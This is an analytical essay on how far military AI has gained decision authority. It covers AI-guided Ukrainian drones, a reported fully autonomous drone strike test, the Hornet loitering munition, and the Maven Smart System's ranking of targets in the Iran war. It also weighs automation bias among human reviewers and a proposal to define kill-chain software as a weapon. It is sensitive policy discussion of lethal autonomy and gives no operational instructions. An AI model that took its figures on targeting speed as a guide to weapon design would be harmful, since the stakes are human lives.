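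If the brigade data are right, the software can partly substitute for a larger number of drones. A unit that wants 100 hits needs 500 drones at a 20% hit rate but only 125 at 80%, so a force short of drones would have a strong reason to adopt it. Ukraine, however, adopted the software while its factories were producing millions of drones, and its companies and officials cite jamming as the reason.

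The current share of drones with terminal guidance is uncertain. Breaking Defense reported in March 2025 that Ukraine had bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, or 0.5% of its drone purchases, and that Bondar estimated Ukraine wanted to raise that share to at least half in 2025. That September, manufacturers told UNITED24 Media that they expected most front-line drones to have guidance within six to nine months. In August 2026, *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, still described equipping all front-line drones with AI as an aim.

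At 4.5 million a year, Ukraine makes 375,000 FPV drones a month. If The Fourth Law's modules go into 30,000 of them, that is roughly 8% of production, and 90,000 would be roughly 24%. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones, so the total AI-enabled share is probably higher. That share has clearly risen a long way from 0.5%, but nothing public shows whether it has reached half.

Jamming can lead an army to delegate the end of an attack to the drone, but Russia instead attached long fiber-optic cables to its drones, which a jammer cannot affect and which keep the pilot in control until impact. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that the cables had worked far better than AI.

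### Choosing a target and finishing an attack

With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target, so the drone counts as semi-autonomous, but that person can't call off the attack if the link is lost. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 400 meters in 14 seconds and 1,000 meters in 36 seconds. In that longer time, a vehicle moving at 80 km/h could travel 800 meters, perhaps into a village. Having the drone take over guidance at 1,000 meters from the target instead of 400 is a small increase in its authority, and it would not show up in a count of drones delivered.

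Independent target selection is much rarer, and the best-known case rests on one person's account. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist that in a mid-2024 test near Bakhmut, ten drones flew with no connection to an operator, searched an area and attacked what they found. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that they hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck, and calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that such a weapon has killed soldiers.

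Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the reported test. The defense ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets. If the account is true, the ten drones in the test had more authority than the millions that pilots flew. The account took two years to become public, so outsiders would probably be slow to learn of other tests.

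Russia's V2U drone is another possible case. Bondar and Mande call it fully autonomous, though they also write that Russia has come closest to true end-to-end autonomy, which suggests Russia has not reached it.

The Hornet, an American-made attack drone with a range of more than 200 km, is harder to classify. Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in about three months, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). A defense source told the magazine Janes that most of these strikes used AI guidance and targeting, and Janes describes the Hornet's tracking system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. If the drone finds trucks along a road on its own, Ukraine already has thousands of weapons that choose what to attack, and the Hornet belongs in the table's empty cell.

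More likely, a person still picks the target. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, describes these drones as homing in "semi-autonomously". DroneXL found in October 2025 that Ukraine deliberately kept people choosing targets for its deep strikes because those drones spend hours over civilian areas. The KSE Institute (2026), part of the Kyiv School of Economics, judged in March that AI in Ukrainian systems was still mainly "human-in-the-loop". The defense ministry also maintains that a human operator makes the final decision on every target. An official assurance is weak evidence about what happens 150 km behind the front, but this one agrees with the other accounts.

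The Fourth Law's published plan for its modules starts with terminal guidance and ends with autonomous search and destroy. UNITED24 Media reported that updates to the module take minutes to install. A drone may need a better camera or chip before it can search for targets well, so carrying out the plan could take longer than installing the updates. Still, an update that adds autonomy could reach tens of thousands of drones already in service.

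### Maven and the level above the single engagement

Everything so far concerns single attacks. Upward creep would have to appear at the levels above them, where the relevant machines are decision-support systems. The most important American one is the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the software company Palantir.

Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other data on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the steps of a strike in Maven. Computer vision finds a possible target in a video feed and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst checks the label. The software then lists the aircraft or missiles that could hit the target and ranks them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

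It also works on a larger scale. Commanders can have it list radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers and rank them by strategic importance, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. After an attack, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Choosing and ranking targets in this way belongs to the operational level.

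Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir says the number has doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS extrapolates to about 80,000 users by 2026. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a permanent program, and it requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for fiscal 2027. NATO's version became fully operational on June 22 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*).

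Replicator's drone deliveries were running late when its deadline passed in August 2025, in the middle of this expansion. The number of people using targeting software was probably on its way to quadrupling at the time. A shortage of drone motors hardly affects Maven, because it spreads through licenses and accounts and can direct missiles and crewed aircraft as well as drones. Drones supply some of its video, but US Central Command's version already drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

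Recent operations show how much commanders now rely on such tools. Defense One cites reports that Pentagon leaders planned the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with AI tools that included Anthropic's chatbot Claude, then part of Maven. In the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. By April 9 the total had passed 13,000, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity (2026).

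A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have spent longer on each, because many people work in parallel and planners had probably examined much of the first day's list before the war. The average over the period to April 9 was about 320 targets a day. Review is more likely to be hurried later in a war, when the software produces new lists from fresh damage reports and the targets may move.

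### Whether advice becomes authority

One objection is that drafting a target list does not give software authority over the strike, just as it does not give a staff officer that authority. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said on March 11 that humans always make the final decision on whether to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. CSIS also describes the software as requiring a user to order each strike. Maven therefore has very little decision authority in the formal sense, regardless of how many people use it.

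The reply is right about the rules, but whether it also holds in practice depends on how often people check the proposals and reject bad ones. There is much less evidence on that.

An Army exercise series in 2023 and 2024 provides indirect evidence. The 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If both groups handled the same number of targets at the same pace, staff time per target fell by 99%. Much of the reduction came from spending less time on data gathering. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that before such tools people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. Even if the software does all the gathering, people would have at most a third as much time to think about each target, because only 1% of the old staff time remains.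 These figures are rough and come from different settings, and the software also does some of the analysis. Still, they cast doubt on CSIS's statement that Maven can speed up decisions with no loss of rigor, because matching the cell's output doesn't show that the smaller staff caught as many errors.

Patriot provides the clearest evidence of what hurried users do. The general who asked for Hawley's study worried about crews' "absolute trust in automation", and the study found that Army culture had taught them to react quickly and trust the system without question. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Patriot case probably overstates the problem for Maven, because headquarters staff usually have minutes or hours where a Patriot crew has seconds. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media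 that an operator is almost always under pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI, but he offered a hypothetical scenario and not data.

During the Iran war, a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, and Defense One reported that questions about AI deepened afterward. The deaths alone don't establish that software proposed the school as a target or that a reviewer skipped a check, because militaries hit wrong targets long before Maven existed. An investigation that recorded what the software proposed, who reviewed it and for how long would be far more useful evidence than the strike.

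Software can also influence a decision by leaving things out. Ukraine's defense ministry reports that its Avengers Labs platform detects 70% of the enemy equipment visible in drone video. A commander who looks only at what the software has flagged will never consider the other 30%. The effect is much the same as if the software had authority to spare those vehicles, though nobody gave it that authority.

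On this evidence, software now shapes the operational choices that people formally make. None of the cases involves software deciding whether to start or widen a war.

### Whether the software is the weapon

Bondar and Mande argue from the wording of Directive 3000.09 that the whole kill chain should be treated as a weapon system. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon does not require the part that selects targets to be inside the part that explodes. Suppose headquarters software spots a fuel truck in a video feed and sends the nearest drone to hit it, with no person involved. Officials who examined only the drone would see a simple machine following instructions, because the software that chose the target runs on a server they never reviewed.

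The directive arguably covers this arrangement already, since no human operator selected the truck. To remove any doubt, Bondar and Mande would extend the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets once activated, including software that commands munitions and directs the force.

Maven would not meet even this wider definition as long as a user orders each strike. Bondar and Mande predict that such software will "soon" work without an operator in the loop, but they also describe how far American systems are from that. They say Maven gives commanders a picture for intelligence and targeting but does not plan missions, keep aircraft out of each other's way or direct thousands of drones in real time. The services are building overlapping systems of their own, and some Army units still struggle with the basic mapping software on their tablets. Much of this could support a skeptic's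 case against upward creep.

The proposal's breadth is a more serious problem. Bondar and Mande would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include software that schedules ammunition deliveries. Senior officials could not review all of that carefully. A narrower rule could require review whenever a software change removes a human approval between detecting a target and striking it. That would catch the most important change here, but it would miss the slower one in which people keep approving and stop checking.

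Bondar and Mande want the United States to experiment with autonomy now, and they regard indefinite caution as a risk. Their model is Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, which began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. Developers added drone coordination, identification of friendly forces, live video with AI analysis and secure messaging as units asked for them. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defense ministry's AI center, told the Associated Press (2026) that full integration of AI across the battlefield may still be several years away. If it comes through dozens of useful additions, as Delta did, officials applying the wider definition would have to decide which addition had made the software a weapon.
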